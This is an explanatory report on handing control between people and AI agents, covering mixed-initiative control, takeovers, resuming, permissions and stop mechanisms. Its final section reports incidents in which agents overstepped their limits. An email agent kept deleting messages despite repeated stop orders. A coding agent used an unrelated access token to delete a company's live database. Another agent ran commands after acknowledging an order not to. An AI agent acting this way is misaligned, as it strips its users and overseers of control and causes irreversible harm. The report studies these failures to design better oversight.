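Under mixed-initiative control, either party can take control at any time. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) tested such a system for disaster response. The operator could drive the robot by hand or let it navigate by itself. A program monitored the robot's performance and could also switch between these two modes.

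In simulation, the robot navigated better this way than when the operator made every switch. Operators also reported less workload and did better at a second task, mentally rotating three-dimensional objects. With a physical robot in a more realistic setting, the operator and the program competed to drive the robot, which the researchers call a conflict for control.

Their earlier work suggests one reason for the conflict. Operators instinctively return to the mode they prefer, while the program chooses a mode based only on performance. For example, an operator might slow down to inspect a crack in a wall. The program could wrongly classify this as poor driving and switch to automatic navigation. The operator would then switch back, and the program would soon register the robot as too slow again.

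LazyDAgger's two thresholds wouldn't solve this problem, because here two parties are reversing each other's decisions. A simple remedy is to give them unequal rights to take control. After the person takes over, the agent may offer to continue but must not take control back by itself.

Deferring to the person leaves them in control even when they are making things worse. Trautman describes a driver who looks up from a phone, wrongly thinks the car is about to crash and jerks the wheel. If touching the wheel gives the driver full control, a safe situation becomes dangerous. Deferring is less risky on a web page, because the page usually stays as it is when the traveller interrupts the agent by mistake.

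### Blending during a correction

When a person takes full control to correct a robot, as in HG-DAgger, the robot may suddenly change direction. *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the robot partly in control during the correction.

The robot's share of control falls when the person pushes hard or in a different direction, or when the situation is unlike those in its training data. If the robot is fully confident and the person pushes in the direction it is moving, the formula gives the robot a 91% share for a push at 20% of full strength, 25% for one at 50%, and almost none for a full push. If the person pushes at right angles to the robot's movement, even a 20% push gives them nearly all the control. The share moves only halfway to its new value at each step, so that the person has time to react.

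Smith and colleagues found that changes between successive movement commands at the start and end of each correction were 57% smoother with blending than with HG-DAgger. Fourteen novices also finished their tasks faster with blending, but they did not find the corrections any smoother. Blending slightly delayed full control, with the robot taking a median of 0.20 seconds to follow the person's movement closely, compared with 0.15 seconds for HG-DAgger. With a fixed share of 50%, it took 1.15 seconds, so adjusting the weight matters a great deal when someone is trying to correct a mistake.

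Smith and colleagues were mainly trying to collect better training data. Robots trained with the blended method on corrections by experienced demonstrators put a can in a cupboard in 70% of attempts, compared with 40% for HG-DAgger. The demonstrators were two of the researchers, and each percentage comes from 20 attempts. The result doesn't show that blending would help someone who just wants to finish a task.

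None of these policies removes errors without making others more likely.

| Policy | Errors it reduces | Errors it adds |
|---|---|---|
| The person always overrides the machine | Unwanted help | The person's slips and panicked reactions take full effect |
| The machine takes over when confident | Slow or clumsy manual control | A confident wrong guess overrides the person |
| Either can take control at any time | One party's failure to notice trouble | Repeated struggles for control |
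| Weighted average | Small inaccuracies in either input | Two good plans can combine into a bad one |
| Average with a safety guard | Collisions the machine can foresee | The machine overrides a person who knows more |
| Planning for several goals | Committing to one guess too early | Unhelpful actions if the real goal isn't on the list |
| Adjusting the path to the person's input | A badly chosen fixed weight | The machine returns to a goal the person has abandoned |

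### Why software can't average two clicks

If the traveller clicks "Cancel" and the agent clicks "Buy", a click halfway between the buttons might land on blank space or a third button. Blending the two inputs could work for a few continuous actions, such as dragging a slider, but most of an agent's actions are choices between separate options.

*Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) addresses the same problem for robots that receive commands such as "up" and "right". No command lies between the two, so the method blends the probabilities of each command instead. If the person chooses "up", the machine chooses "right" and the weights are equal, the robot goes up half the time and right the other half. Over many small steps, that can produce a sensible route. For a single payment, the same method would decide at random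 whether the traveller buys the ticket.

Software therefore needs other kinds of arbitration:

- **Turns.** Only one party can act at a time, and the other's input has no effect until the turn passes.
- **Locks.** Whoever is using something, such as the date field or the whole booking, reserves it until they finish.
- **Priority for the person.** Both can act, but a change by the person cancels whatever the agent was about to do.
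- **Separate workspaces.** Each works on their own copy, and someone later decides which to keep.
- **Merged edits.** The software combines both sets of changes and asks for a decision only where they changed the same thing.

### A race to the "Buy" button

The differences matter most when the person and the agent act at almost the same time. Suppose the traveller has approved €265 for tomorrow's flight and is watching the live browser, which both can control. The agent takes a screenshot and decides to click "Buy". Two seconds later, the traveller learns that the meeting has moved and changes the date to the following day, when the flight costs €310. One second after that, the agent's click arrives, based on a screenshot that is now three seconds old.

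If the airline's site has already registered the new date, this is what happens under each policy.

| Policy | What the software does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Accepts both inputs | A €310 ticket that the traveller never approved |
| Turns, during the agent's turn | Ignores the new date | Tomorrow's ticket, which the traveller no longer wants |
| Lock, if the agent locked the booking before paying | Refuses the new date | Tomorrow's ticket |
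| Lock, if the traveller locked the booking by opening the date menu | Refuses the agent's click | No purchase |
| Priority for the person | Accepts the new date and cancels the click | No purchase |
| Separate workspaces | Changes the date only in the traveller's copy | Tomorrow's ticket |
| Merged edits | Accepts both, because they affect different parts of the page | A €310 ticket |

Changing the date and buying the approved ticket were both sensible actions, but merging them produces a purchase that nobody chose. A merge can detect that two people typed different dates into one field, but it won't detect that the "Buy" button depends on the date unless someone has programmed that connection.

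Separate workspaces are good for drafts, because the traveller can discard one of two versions of an email. They don't help with the payment, since both copies of the booking charge the same card.

Locks and turns prevent mixed results, but they can keep the traveller out when the traveller most needs to act. A lock can also stay on after it's needed. If the traveller opens the date menu and then puts the phone away, the agent can't finish the booking before the airline's hold ends. The lock could expire after a minute, but then the agent might start acting while the traveller is still thinking.

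Giving the person priority works best in this example, although an accidental change could cancel a purchase the traveller wanted. Scrolling or moving the cursor shouldn't count as a change. Priority helps only if the traveller acts before the agent clicks. If they changed the date a second later, it would be too late to stop the purchase, even if the software's stop command worked perfectly.

The software should therefore also check that the approval is still valid. When the traveller approves the purchase, the software can record the date, price and passenger, then compare them with the page just before clicking "Buy". In the race, the date and price no longer match, so the software would hold back the click and ask again. It should compare only details that matter, and ignore changes such as a countdown on the page. The details could still change after the check but before the click reaches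 the airline. Only the airline can catch this, by refusing an order if the details have changed.

### Working alongside an agent

These rules prevent conflicting actions but don't specify what a person's edit means for the rest of the task. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* with professional designers, who worked on web pages in the design program Figma while an agent built parts of the same pages.

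Ten designers used the first version of the agent, which showed its work step by step. The agent monitored the whole canvas but couldn't distinguish the designer's changes from its own, so it sometimes misread or reversed them. Designers who experienced this stopped editing while the agent was working, even when they saw good moments to help.

The researchers then built Cleo, which keeps separate records of what the agent and the user do. It gives the user's edits priority and changes its plan only if those edits conflict with the plan or suggest a new direction. Its instructions forbid it to delete or reverse a user's changes unless the user asks.

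Twelve other designers used Cleo for two tasks, one lasting 30 minutes and the other 40. On the second day, they watched recordings of their work and explained what they had been doing. The researchers analysed 255 turns, each covering the agent's work on one request. Designers often did several things in the same turn, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| What the designer did while the agent worked | Share of turns |
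|---|---|
| Watched without intervening | 70.2% |
| Left the agent to it and did something else | 69.4% |
| Edited, copied or completed part of the work | 33.7% |
| Gave a new instruction | 26.7% |
| Stopped the agent | 7.1% |

Designers tended to join in directly when they had nothing else to do and found it easier to show a change than to describe it. If they had work of their own, they were more likely to give a spoken instruction. They stopped the agent when they didn't know how to intervene or thought it couldn't do the task.

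Designers intervened partly because of the agent's mistakes. Its work fell below the designer's standard in 15.3% of turns, and it misunderstood the task in 10.6%. Designers also joined in because they wanted to see or use results sooner (14.5%), were ready to refine details (9.8%), or got a new idea from the unfinished work (4.3%). A more accurate agent would therefore not remove every reason for designers to work at the same time as the agent.

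Whether designers wanted the agent to adopt an edit depended on why they had made it. Son and colleagues identify five kinds of simultaneous work and suggest how an agent should respond. Similar situations could come up in the flight booking.

| What the person does | What the agent should do | In the flight example |
|---|---|---|
| Edits one item to demonstrate a change | Apply the change to similar items | The traveller corrects a surname, and the agent uses that spelling on later forms |
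| Works on the same item as the agent | Keep the edit and work around it | The traveller picks a meal while the agent fills in the rest of the page |
| Finishes something the agent hasn't started | Remove it from the plan | The traveller chooses a seat, so the agent skips the seat map |
| Copies unfinished work to develop it separately | Leave the copy alone and continue with the original | The traveller opens the search in another tab to try other dates |
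| Copies part of a result for their own use | Preserve that part and continue | The traveller pastes the flight number into an email |

The study gives better evidence of what designers tried to do than of how well Cleo worked. The second study had no comparison group, and the 255 turns came from only 12 people. Designers can also undo most changes in Figma, so a wrong guess about an edit does little harm. But if the traveller changes the date in a second tab just to compare prices, an agent that treats the change as an instruction could book the wrong day.

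A computer-use agent would also find it harder to tell who had changed what than Cleo, which worked through Figma's own operations. An agent that relies on screenshots may see a different date on the page without knowing whether the traveller chose it or the website reset the form. The surrounding software should record the person's clicks and keystrokes and tell the agent which changes the person made, leaving out passwords and card numbers.

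Cleo's rule against reversing the user's changes can preserve a mistake. If the traveller accidentally deletes a digit from their phone number, the agent should point out the missing digit before submitting the form. If the agent can't tell whether an edit was meant for one field or the whole booking, it should leave the edit in place and ask before changing anything else to match.

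## Returning control to the agent

Suppose the traveller takes over the browser to choose a seat. They pick 14C, decide to bring a suitcase after all, add it for €35, and tap "Hand back". The agent's last screenshot, which shows a seat map that failed to load, is now out of date, and so is its plan to reload the map. The agent also has to work out why the total is now €300 and whether the traveller meant to spend that much.

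A handback is therefore also a handoff, but this time it is the agent that has missed what happened. It can read a new page faster than the traveller can, but it may continue with its old plan. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, for a product since withdrawn, describes an agent that "attempts to continue from the prior workflow state" after a takeover. That works if the traveller only typed a password, but not if they changed the booking.

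### The steps of resuming

1. The person signals that they have finished. A pause in their typing isn't enough, because the traveller may be looking for a passport.
2. The software discards any action the agent chose before the takeover, and the agent takes a fresh screenshot.
3. The software compares the booking with the version it saved when the takeover began. The seat has changed from none to 14C, the bags from none to one, and the total from €265 to €300.
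4. The agent revises its plan. It drops the seat map and goes on to the payment page.
5. If the goal may have changed, the agent asks. The suitcase doesn't need its own question, because the payment approval will show the €300. If the traveller had switched to the flight that lands at 14:00, the agent should check that landing before noon no longer matters.

An action can become wrong within seconds of the agent choosing it. In one case from *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026), an agent playing a colour-matching game chose the cyan square, but the squares moved during the 5.8 seconds the agent took to produce the click. A monitoring program discarded the click, which would have hit orange, and the agent's next click solved the task. Most takeovers last longer than 5.8 seconds, so an action chosen before a takeover may also be wrong by the time the agent regains control.

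A screenshot of the payment page may not show a suitcase the traveller added during a takeover, so the comparison should cover the whole booking. Yang and colleagues' TaskVM marks outside changes as conflicts for the user to settle instead of silently overwriting them. After a takeover, that would mean asking the traveller about the suitcase they had just added. It would be better to accept the person's changes and ask only about those that contradict the goal.

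An agent should keep its goal when it revises its plan. In a demonstration in *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), a robot had opened a drawer and was about to pick up a key when a person took the key away. The robot kept the unfinished task in memory, and when the key was returned, it reassessed the scene and put the key in place. This single demonstration doesn't show how reliably the method works.

### How well agents cope with a changed screen

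No published experiment seems to measure how often computer-use agents notice what a person changed during a takeover. The closest test may be *WorldGUI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which gave agents 111 tasks in programs such as PowerPoint and 500 altered versions of those tasks. In the altered versions, a script had already done some of the steps or opened an unrelated tab or menu. If a menu is already open, for example, an agent that clicks it as planned will close it.

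The best agent, which used GPT-5.1, solved 68% of the tasks from the normal start and 41% of the altered versions, a drop of 27 percentage points. Four skilled people averaged about 92% and 84%, a drop of 8 points. (I calculated the separate rates from the published results.) When the script had already done part of the work, the case most like a takeover, the agent solved 52%.

Zhao and colleagues' agent compares each planned step with the screen and can skip or rewrite it. Using GPT-4o, the agent solved 26.0% of all tasks with this check and 19.8% without it. The check helped at least as much from normal starts, so it is more a good general precaution than a specific fix for stale plans. These agents also started each task fresh, whereas a resuming agent has an old plan that may mislead it.

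In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested agents that already had a plan. Partway through each of 165 web tasks, a simulated user added, corrected or withdrew a requirement. When the user added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5, the best of six models, completed 55% of the tasks, compared with 13% when it wasn't told about it. In one failed run, an agent was comparing walking and driving times when the user changed the starting point. The agent left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong route.

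Those users said exactly what had changed, unlike a traveller who silently adds a suitcase. An explanation can help a lot. *Plover* (2026) reports that after an expert gave advice, marked up the screen or edited the agent's plan, 17 of 26 failed runs succeeded fully and 6 partly. The expert was the paper's first author, so ordinary users would probably do worse.

How the software presents earlier work also matters. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) had one model continue another's work on 739 tasks. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4. The first three kinds of information in the table were about the same length.

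| What the model received | Tasks in which it met every requirement |
|---|---|
| A prose summary | 42.8% |
| The latest part of the transcript | 44.7% |
| A structured record of facts, decisions, completed actions and remaining work | 52.1% |
| The full history | 57.9% |
| The correct state, supplied by the researchers | 85.3% |

The last figure is inflated because many of the tasks mostly involved reporting the state. But the structured record did better than prose of similar length, so a list of changed fields is probably a better handback message than a paragraph.

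An agent may repeat a step even when the record clearly states that it is complete. Li and colleagues tested six models on 19 tasks in which the record stated that an address update was complete, and 2 of the 114 attempts repeated the update. Both came from the same task, so they don't give a reliable error rate. Repeating an address update is harmless, but a repeated payment would charge the traveller twice. If the traveller has paid during the takeover, the software should block another payment for the same trip rather than rely on the agent to remember the first.

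### What to record during a takeover

An agent that records nothing while the traveller is in control can't capture their card number, but afterwards it can learn what they did only from what remains on the page. Operator's takeover mode and ChatGPT agent both worked this way.

*Takeover Mode*, the manual for the desktop agent Bytebot, describes the opposite design. The software logs the user's clicks, scrolls and key presses in the same format as the agent's own actions, and takes screenshots before and after each one. The agent can then see that the traveller opened the baggage menu before the price rose. It can also see any password they type, so Bytebot warns users not to enter anything they don't want in a screenshot. Users can log in beforehand in a separate Desktop tab, where the software records nothing, but this doesn't help if the airline unexpectedly requests a security code halfway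 through.

Recordings can also outlast the task. Cua's *Human-in-the-Loop*, a guide for developers, explains how to save a person's actions and screenshots as examples for training a model. A password typed during a recording could end up in the training data.

A full log reduces the person's privacy and is less useful than it may seem, because a record of clicks doesn't include the person's reasons. Bytebot advises users to explain in the chat what they are doing and why. If the traveller types "added a bag, please continue", that message gives the agent more information than 30 screenshots would.

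As a compromise, the software can compare the form before and after the takeover and pass on only the changes, leaving out passwords and card numbers. The agent would receive "seat 14C, one bag, €300, signed in". This works less well when the private information isn't in a labelled field, as when the traveller opens a personal email to find a booking code. The agent's first screenshot after the handback could also capture whatever the traveller left open, so the software should return to the booking page before the screenshot is taken.

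AWS's *Amazon Nova Act User Guide*, which covers Amazon's browser agent, recommends having a human take over for logins and keeping comprehensive logs of all human interventions. Developers can do both by logging the time, page and outcome of each intervention but not the keystrokes.

### Done, failed or no answer

Cloudflare's *Human in the Loop* describes an interface that returns only the result of a handoff. Cloudflare runs remote browsers that developers control with scripts. When a script needs help, it sends a person instructions and a link to the live browser. The person does the work and selects "Done" or "Failed", and the script receives that answer, with a reason if the handoff failed. The developer can set a time limit of up to 30 minutes, after which the script receives a notice that nobody finished. Without a limit, the script waits indefinitely.

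A person can press "Done" without having logged in. One of Cloudflare's sample scripts doesn't check for this. Once the person presses the button, it reports a successful login and opens the account settings. A second sample has no button and watches the page until a username appears. This confirms the login, but the script could resume while the person is still busy with something else. It makes sense to use both the button and the check, so that the person says when they have finished and the software confirms that they are signed in.

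"Failed" can also mean either that the page broke or that the person refused. Cloudflare suggests telling a reviewer to select it if they don't approve the contents of a shopping cart, so a refusal produces the same result as a broken page unless the script interprets the reason. The agent might reasonably try another way to buy the ticket after a broken page, but it shouldn't after a refusal. Four choices would serve the traveller better: "Done, continue", "I couldn't do it", "I don't want this" and "I'll finish it myself".

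Users sometimes leave without returning control to the agent. In Bytebot, the task gets stuck if they close the task page this way. A time limit prevents that, but when it expires, the agent may not know whether the user forgot to return control or is still typing. The agent can send a reminder, but it shouldn't take a lack of response as permission to resume.

The limit also has to fit the rest of the task. In Cloudflare's sample, the browser link expires after five minutes but the script waits for ten, so someone who opens the message after seven minutes may find that the link no longer works. In the flight example, the reminder should come well before the airline's hold ends at 18:42.

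### Three ways to read one action

Suppose the agent picks a middle seat on another trip, and the traveller takes over and changes it to an aisle seat. The traveller may be correcting only this step, expressing a lasting preference for aisle seats, or starting to finish the booking alone. If the agent misinterprets the change, the problem it causes depends on which of these it wrongly assumes.

| What the traveller meant | What the agent assumes | What goes wrong |
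|---|---|---|
| A correction of this seat | A lasting preference | It pays extra for aisle seats on later trips |
| A correction of this seat | The traveller will finish | It waits, and the airline releases the fare |
| A lasting preference | A correction of this seat | It picks a middle seat on the next trip |
| A lasting preference | The traveller will finish | It waits, and doesn't save the preference |
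| To finish the booking alone | A correction of this seat | It starts clicking while the traveller is paying |
| To finish the booking alone | A lasting preference | It saves a rule that the traveller never intended |

If the traveller explicitly hands control back, the agent can be fairly sure they don't want to do the rest themselves. The agent shouldn't infer what they want from past behaviour alone, even though some users in the CowCorpus study usually finished a task themselves once they had stepped in.

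Telling a correction from a preference is harder. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026), a robotics paper, treats a correction as evidence that the person preferred the new movement to the one the robot had planned, but not that it was the movement they wanted most. Likewise, the traveller may have wanted a window seat but taken an aisle seat because none were left by the window.

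The timing of a takeover contains information too. According to *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), earlier research has mostly used the correction itself and neglected when or why the person intervened. But the last action before a takeover isn't always the cause. *ChairNav* (2026) reports 1,117 takeovers of a self-driving wheelchair, averaging about 1.5 seconds each. Because people react late and dissatisfaction can build up, its training method also applies each correction to the moments before the takeover. Similarly, a traveller who takes over at the seat map may want to fix a date from three pages earlier, which is another reason to compare the whole booking.

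If the agent saves a preference, it also needs to save the circumstances. *LiveAsset* (2026) proposes comparing the user's correction with the agent's original and revised results. The system then stores the context, an explanation of what the user wanted, and requirements that software can check in later tasks. Even with this record, the agent can't tell from one aisle-seat booking whether the traveller wants an aisle seat on every flight or only on long ones.

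I would have the agent assume that a change applies only to the current booking. If that's wrong, the traveller has to correct the seat again next time, but a mistaken lasting rule can keep costing money unnoticed. The agent can ask "Aisle seats from now on?" after it has bought the ticket, when there is no deadline.

### What a login or payment permits

When the traveller signs in to buy one ticket and hands control back, the agent may also be able to cancel other trips, spend air miles and use a stored card. The login therefore gives the agent more access than the traveller agreed to let it use.

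This access can last beyond the task. OpenAI keeps users of its cloud browser signed in for later tasks until the session expires or they clear the site's data. This changed recently. An earlier version of OpenAI's help page said that saved cookies could not sign the browser in to websites. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* dates the new sign-in feature to 25 August and notes that the saved cookie opens the account without a password or second factor. Hiding the password from the model therefore doesn't keep the agent out of the account. OpenAI still requires separate approval for bookings and payments.

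OpenAI limits payments more tightly. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a payment system that requires a security check for every purchase and never gives the agent the card details. The user first reviews the seller, items, total and card, according to OpenAI's release notes, *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026). Approving one ticket therefore doesn't permit the agent to buy the next. Approval alone also doesn't confirm an order, according to the notes, so the agent still has to look for the airline's confirmation. These checks may loosen, since *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that OpenAI ultimately wants agents to have more control.

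Approvals can last longer than users expect. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined eight coding agents and found that several carry approvals over into later tasks or sessions. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which an agent can open a resource only if the resource belongs to its current assignment and a user with access has delegated that access. In the paper's travel example, the delegation lapses after an hour. The restriction to one assignment also matters, because with only a time limit the agent could cancel the traveller's other trips during that hour.

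In the flight example, permission could work like this.

| What the traveller did during the takeover | What the agent may do next | What needs new permission |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in | Use the account for this booking | Changing other trips, spending miles, or using the account for another task |
| Added a suitcase | Include it in the total | Paying the €300 |
| Paid for the ticket | Find the booking reference and save the receipt | Buying insurance, a hotel room or a second ticket |

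When the booking is complete, the software should sign out of the airline's site unless the traveller asks to stay signed in. Logging in again for the next trip is a small nuisance for someone who flies twice a year, but an accounts clerk who uses the same expense system every day might reasonably choose to stay signed in.

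## When a person tries to take control and cannot

In the examples so far, the agent gave up control whenever the traveller took over, but real agents don't always do so. In February 2026, one kept clearing out its user's inbox while she repeatedly messaged it to stop. In April, another deleted a company's live database before anyone could object.

### What the public record contains

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected cases like these from two public databases, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. They searched 3,754 records for agent products, for the tag "agentic", and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they checked the remaining 950 against the original news reports and kept 695 in which a deployed agent had caused harm in its dealings with people. They use "agent" broadly, so the collection includes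 chatbots and voice assistants.

Two of the researchers sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, revising the definitions over more than sixteen rounds. To test the final definitions, both classified the same 139 incidents separately. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.91 for each of the two categories about failed attempts to take control.

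| Category | Definition | Incidents | At low autonomy | At high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but nobody has a real chance to stop the action before it takes effect | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | Someone recognises the problem and tries to stop the agent or take over, but doesn't regain control | 42 | 25 | 17 |

At low autonomy, the user takes part in everything the agent contributes, while at high autonomy the agent leads and the user only delegates, approves or observes. One incident can fall into several categories, so the two totals may overlap.

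Many of the 25 low-autonomy cases in the second row would not count as handoffs in the sense used here. In one, the companion chatbot Replika kept making sexual advances to users who had rejected them. This is a serious failure, but the users were not trying to take back control of a browser. The 17 high-autonomy cases are closer to handoffs. In one, an Australian telecoms company's software kept sending technicians out by mistake while staff tried to stop it.

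Wang and colleagues warn that their counts describe the public record, not how often agents fail, and they draw no conclusions from the differences between the counts. Journalists write about failures such as deleted databases, but nobody files a report when an agent stops as told. The researchers also checked 280 of the records their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the collection, which suggests that about 230 are missing overall. The high-autonomy incidents are mostly recent, so comparing them with the others partly compares new products with old ones.

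### The inbox

Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, connected the agent OpenClaw to her email. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshot of the conversation. She asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software compacted the conversation, replacing the earlier part with a shorter version to make room. The shorter version left out her instruction to wait.

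At 6:00 pm, Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes, she told it not to do that, then to stop and not do anything, and finally typed "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini it was working on and ended the process there.

Wang and colleagues report that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, but some of them may have been recoverable. A command in the screenshot moves messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days, and the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* lists the case as an attempt to delete them.

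This handoff failed when Yue notified the agent's software of the trouble. She had spotted it herself and sent messages within a minute or so, but the software treated them as more conversation. A safeguard had already failed, because the agent should have waited for her approval before changing anything.

Yue might have stopped the agent by typing "/stop". An older copy of *Slash commands*, a page of the agent's manual for version 2026.2.20, already lists that command, although no public account establishes which version or settings she had. The release notes for a test version numbered 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026) add two phrases she had typed, "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", to those that halt the agent. The notes don't mention her, and under their strict rule the phrase must still stand alone, so "Stop don't do anything" would probably still not count. Nobody should have to remember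 the right phrase while their email is disappearing, and a stop button on the phone would have spared her that. Better still, the software could have blocked deletions until she approved them. Then losing the instruction would have done no harm.

### The database

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes how a programming agent deleted the company's live database on a Friday in April. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's test environment when its credentials didn't match. It searched for others, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion took nine seconds and a single request, and Railway's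 system required no confirmation.

The token let the agent do far more than its task required. Crane had created it to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete data. He writes that Railway offers no way to limit a token's powers. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the company's website didn't make it obvious which to choose.

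The next morning, customers arrived at rental counters that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* also reports, so the loss lasted only days. Much of the story's fame comes from Crane's account, which he wrote before the recovery.

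The handoff failed here at the first stage, the trigger. A credential mismatch is a good reason to ask for help, but the agent never asked, so nobody had a notice to respond to. Watching closely wouldn't have been enough either, because the attentive traveller in the time-budget example needed nine seconds to stop an agent, and stopping this agent after it had sent the request could not have recalled the request.

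A narrower token would have prevented the deletion, and so would a confirmation that the agent couldn't complete by itself, which is what Crane asks for. Railway instead changed its programming interface, which had deleted volumes immediately, to keep them for 48 hours. Its dashboard, the website where people manage their projects, already did this and also asked for confirmation. A computer-use agent clicking through the dashboard would have had both protections, which is one advantage of making agents use the same screens as people.

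### Why a stop can fail

Yue's messages went into the same channel as every other instruction. A model processes "stop" there as one more piece of text to weigh against the rest, and it can give it too little weight. Crane cites a Cursor agent that acknowledged a user's order, "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and then ran more commands. The web agents that Zou and colleagues tested made a milder version of this mistake when they kept following a request the user had already changed. The remedy is to have ordinary software catch the stop before it reaches the model. OpenClaw's *Slash commands* describes how the gateway, the program that passes messages to the agent, handles certain commands itself.

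Even when a stop message reaches the agent, it may arrive in the middle of an action. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, a message sent while the agent is working does not interrupt a tool that is already running. This hardly matters for a click, but a tool call can take much longer. One command in Yue's screenshot included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". If a single call contains the whole loop, it will empty the inbox before the stop takes effect.

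Further actions may also be waiting in a queue. In its current default mode, OpenClaw can skip sequential steps that haven't started, but never steps it has launched as a parallel batch. In two other modes, it holds the user's message until the whole run is over, so a plain "stop" would be read too late to have any effect on that run. A separate mode aborts the run. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) includes failures to respond to interruption in a safety test of 12 models. Across sixteen kinds of risk, 47.1% of simulated episodes were unsafe, but this figure doesn't measure how often stops fail.

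Finally, the person may be away from the machine. A German man's Amazon Alexa started playing loud music at two in the morning while he was out. He couldn't turn it off from his phone, and it played until the police entered his flat and unplugged it. Wang and colleagues observe that people in their collection who regained control generally did so from outside the conversation, through a second device, an administrator or the plug. The traveller on the train can't unplug the machine, because the browser is running in a data centre. Their stop button has to work over a phone connection, without the model's cooperation, and it should confirm that the agent has stopped.

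### Where a stop leaves the task

Feng and colleagues point out that designers must also decide what happens to an action in progress. The agent could finish the current step, stop immediately, or undo what it has done.

Suppose the traveller already has a ticket for the 07:10 flight and asks the agent to switch to the one that lands at 14:00. The agent cancels the old ticket, starts to pay for the new one, and plans to email the hotel afterwards. The traveller presses "Stop" while the payment is going through.

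| What the stop does | What happens next | What is left half-finished |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes the current step | The payment completes, and the agent sends no email | The traveller has the new ticket, but the hotel expects them in the morning |
| Aborts at once | The browser closes before the airline replies | The old ticket is gone, and the traveller doesn't know if they have paid for a new one |
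| Rolls back | The agent tries to cancel the new ticket and buy back the old one | The traveller may owe two fees, and has no ticket if the 07:10 flight has sold out |

Finishing the step looks best here only because of the timing. If the traveller had pressed the button a few seconds earlier, during the cancellation, the agent would have completed the cancellation and stopped, leaving them with no ticket. The end of a step isn't always a safe place to stop. Designers can create safe places by reordering the steps, so that the agent buys the new ticket before it cancels the old one. The traveller would then briefly hold two tickets, which is better than being left without one.

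Aborting at once was clearly right for Yue's inbox. Each deletion was separate, so an interrupted run would have left more emails in place. But interrupting a file save can corrupt the file, so a single rule for every stop will sometimes be wrong. A reasonable default is to start nothing new, let a short action such as a payment finish, and interrupt anything that repeats. The software should then show which of these it did.

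### Rolling back

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, work out how far back an agent should go when the user changes the request midway. They sort actions much as Yang and colleagues do, into reversible, compensatable and irreversible, and add a class for those that change nothing, such as reading a page. When an agent goes back, it may have to compensate for past actions, for example by paying an airline's cancellation fee, and it may lose work. If it doesn't go back far enough, an action that conflicts with the new request remains in place. Going back further than necessary can only increase the compensation and the lost work. The agent should therefore return to the point just before the earliest conflicting action that it can't undo exactly.

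For example, an agent might book a flight, then book a taxi from the airport, then email the hotel an arrival time. The traveller then writes that a friend will pick them up. The taxi is the earliest action that conflicts with this message, so the agent keeps the flight and cancels the taxi. But the published procedure also reverses every action after the earliest conflict, so the agent would send the hotel a correction to an email that was still right. An agent that can tell which actions depend on each other should cancel only the taxi.

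In 1,008 test runs with simulated tools, this method produced results about as good as starting over, while wasting 14.6 times fewer completed steps. Zhai and colleagues also argue that no planning method can avoid the cancellation fee or recall a final payment. This follows from how they define the classes, but in practice it means that the way to make agents easier to correct is to change the tools they use. Railway's 48-hour delay did this by making a final action reversible.

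Few agent systems can undo actions outside their own memory, such as a payment or a deletion. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in 27 of 435 works, and that figure includes systems that only correct a stored fact. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) presents a method that logs each tool call and then reverses the calls, starting with the latest. If RAC has no way to reverse a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. That is dangerous for a computer-use agent, whose main tool is a click. A click has no fixed opposite, and a click that sends an email looks the same in the log as one that opens a menu.

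It is safer to assume that an unknown action can't be undone. Yang and colleagues have their system show a preview before any rollback, marking the effects it can't reverse, so that users don't expect too much from an "Undo" button. Reversal can also fail partway. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), which concerns the repair of computer servers, has the software log such a failure and alert an operator, without trying to undo the rollback. An agent that can't buy back the 07:10 ticket should likewise stop and hand over to the traveller before it spends any more money.

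### Repairing the damage

Undoing an agent's action doesn't always repair the damage. If an agent posts staff records in a public channel, deleting the message doesn't make people forget what they read. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang et al., 2026) studies what an agent should do next in such cases.

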